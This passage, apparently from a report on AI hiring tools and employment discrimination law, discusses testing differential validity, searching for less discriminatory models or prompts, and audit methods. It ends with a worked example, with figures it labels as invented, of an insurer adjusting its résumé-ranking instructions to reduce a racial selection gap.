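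Many employers are too small to test whether ratings predict performance equally well for different groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting even an overall correlation of 0.20 between ratings and performance, an employer needs records for about 190 clerks. Detecting a difference in that correlation between groups takes far more data. A study would need about 3,000 workers in each group to have the same chance of detecting the gap in the General Aptitude Test Battery's validity (0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for nonminority workers).

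So even a large insurer can't check differential validity of this size by itself. It can check whether the job matches the instructions, whether ratings are stable, and whether selection rates differ. Measuring how accurate the ratings are for each group requires a joint study, and the provider is the obvious party to organize one because it knows which customers use the same model.

### Searching for less discriminatory alternatives

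Equally accurate models can differ widely in their selection rates, a phenomenon computer scientists call *model multiplicity*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) therefore argues that the law should require companies that develop or deploy predictive models in areas such as employment to search for a model with less disparate impact. Under the usual three-step disparate impact test, the plaintiff has to find the alternative, and Raghavan and Kim note that very few plaintiffs win this way.

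Defendants might answer that accuracy and equal selection rates conflict. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated when this is true. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of good workers it selects minus the share of poor workers it selects, with the second share weighted by how serious it is to select a poor worker. Suppose two groups are the same size, 60% of one and 40% of the other would do good work, and selecting a poor worker is as serious as rejecting a good one. A perfect model scores 1, and the best rule with equal selection rates scores 0.8. A model that selects 70% of the good workers and 40% of the poor ones scores 0.3, so some rule with equal selection rates is at least as useful. Accuracy and equal selection rates conflict only for models far more accurate than most hiring tests.

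That proof assumes everyone's true performance is known, so it shows that a better rule exists but not how to find it. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory rule can be computationally intractable, although a company with full information about the population can feasibly find a close approximation.

They then tried a realistic search, training 100 similar models, picking the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and checking it on another. On the Adult income data, the chosen model's gap was smaller than average by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 1 or less for random forests. Usefulness rose slightly for random forests and fell somewhat for logistic regression. On the smaller German Credit dataset, the search achieved almost nothing. The chosen model had the smallest gap on the second set of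 data only about 1% of the time, roughly the same as picking one of the 100 at random.

Luck explains this kind of failure, and it would also affect a search over prompts. Suppose an insurer tries 60 versions of its instructions, each on a different sample of 100 men and 100 women, and every version has a true selection rate of 30% for men and 20% for women. The version that looks best would typically appear to select women at a rate about 4 percentage points higher than men. Testing all the versions on the same applicants reduces the problem but does not remove it, so the insurer should check the chosen version on new applicants.

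*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a rule for when to stop searching for a less discriminatory version of a model. If another version costs $100 to train and test, and a one-point reduction in the gap between groups is worth $10,000 to the company, it should stop when the expected improvement from one more version falls below 0.01 points. The company doesn't know the expected improvement, so the method calculates an upper limit on it from the versions already tried. The company could show the result to a court.

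Improvements shrink quickly because each new version has to beat the best so far. After 60 random tries, the next one has only a 1 in 61 chance of doing so. In tests on credit and housing data, the gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases was tiny after fewer than 10. The guarantee assumes that a fixed procedure generates the versions at random. An insurer could meet this condition by having a language model paraphrase the insurer's instructions, but not by rewriting them by hand after each result. The guarantee also covers only that procedure, so a better alternative of a different kind, such as a structured interview, might still exist.

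Plaintiffs have a harder task because they rarely have the employer's data or computing power. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for plaintiffs to prove that an alternative exists without building it. An expert would train as few as seven small models, plot a line showing the best available combinations of accuracy and equality, and use a formula to predict where that line would lie for a model as large as the employer's. The employer would have to hand over a small sample of its training data and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. The researchers tested the formula only on artificial data, so a court would have good reason to be cautious.

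With a general-purpose model, a plaintiff may not need to train a new model to show that an alternative exists. The plaintiff's expert could run the same model with different instructions, or a rival model, on the employer's past applicants. Such comparisons can find real differences, as Castleman and colleagues' experiment did between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The plaintiff would still need the applicants' data. Another alternative is to lower the cutoff. Interviewing more people usually raises the impact ratio, but the employer has to pay for the additional interviews.

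The legal objection is that a company choosing between models by their racial results is making a decision based on race. The Office of Legal Counsel takes roughly this view of any change meant to alter the racial balance. One good reply is that the chosen model doesn't use race as an input and applies the same instructions and cutoff to everyone. Another is that Title VII itself holds employers liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, which they can hardly identify without comparing groups. The timing also helps, because *Ricci* allows employers to consider fairness while they design a test. No Supreme Court decision has settled how these arguments apply to choosing between models.

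### An illustration: a release file for résumé ranking

Suppose a provider publishes a file on how its model ranks résumés for clerical jobs, and an insurer wants to rely on that file. All figures in this example are invented.

| Subject | What the provider reports | What the insurer must still test |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | One fixed version of the model and one set of instructions | Its own instructions and company description |
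| Jobs | 20 clerical job advertisements | Whether its job is similar, using a job analysis |
| Names | White names ahead by 1 point on average; 90% of similar jobs between −1.8 and 3.8 points | Selection rates of its real applicants at its own cutoff |
| Qualifications | Better-qualified candidate chosen in 94% of pairs | Whether those qualifications matter for its job |
| Consistency | 44 of the top 50 unchanged on a second run | The same check on its own applicants |
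| Performance | Correlation of 0.22 for 600 clerks at 20 insurers (95% interval 0.14 to 0.29) | Error rates of the clerks it hires |
| Not tested | Age, disability, accuracy by group, other kinds of work | Selection rates by age and disability where it has data |

Zhao and Wei's ranking of evidence about recruitment tools is useful for reading such a file. It goes from single facts and one person's match with one job up to whole lists and employment outcomes. They say a stronger claim needs "new evidence rather than a more persuasive interpretation of a lower-level score". The 94% comes from comparing two candidates at a time, so it doesn't show that the model can rank 400 people well. The correlation is evidence about outcomes, but only for insurers that used those instructions.

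The insurer then uses its own instructions to run the model on last year's 400 applicants, 240 of them white and 160 Black. The top 50 consist of 38 white and 12 Black applicants. The selection rates are 15.8% and 7.5%, the impact ratio is 0.47, and the gap is statistically significant (z = 2.5). The provider's name test did not detect this gap because it compared identical résumés.

The insurer reviews the ratings and finds that its instructions give credit for a bookkeeping certificate, which fewer of the Black applicants hold. Its job analysis shows that new clerks learn bookkeeping in the training course, so the certificate isn't needed. The insurer deletes that instruction for all applicants and runs the model again. The top 50 now include 33 white and 17 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.77, which is still just below four-fifths. But the gap is no longer significant, and replacing one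 white applicant with one Black applicant would raise the ratio to 0.84.

Before adopting the new instructions, the insurer should use its current clerks' error records to check that the new instructions predict performance about as well as the old ones. It should also recalculate the ratio for the next round of applicants, because it chose these instructions after seeing their results for last year's applicants.
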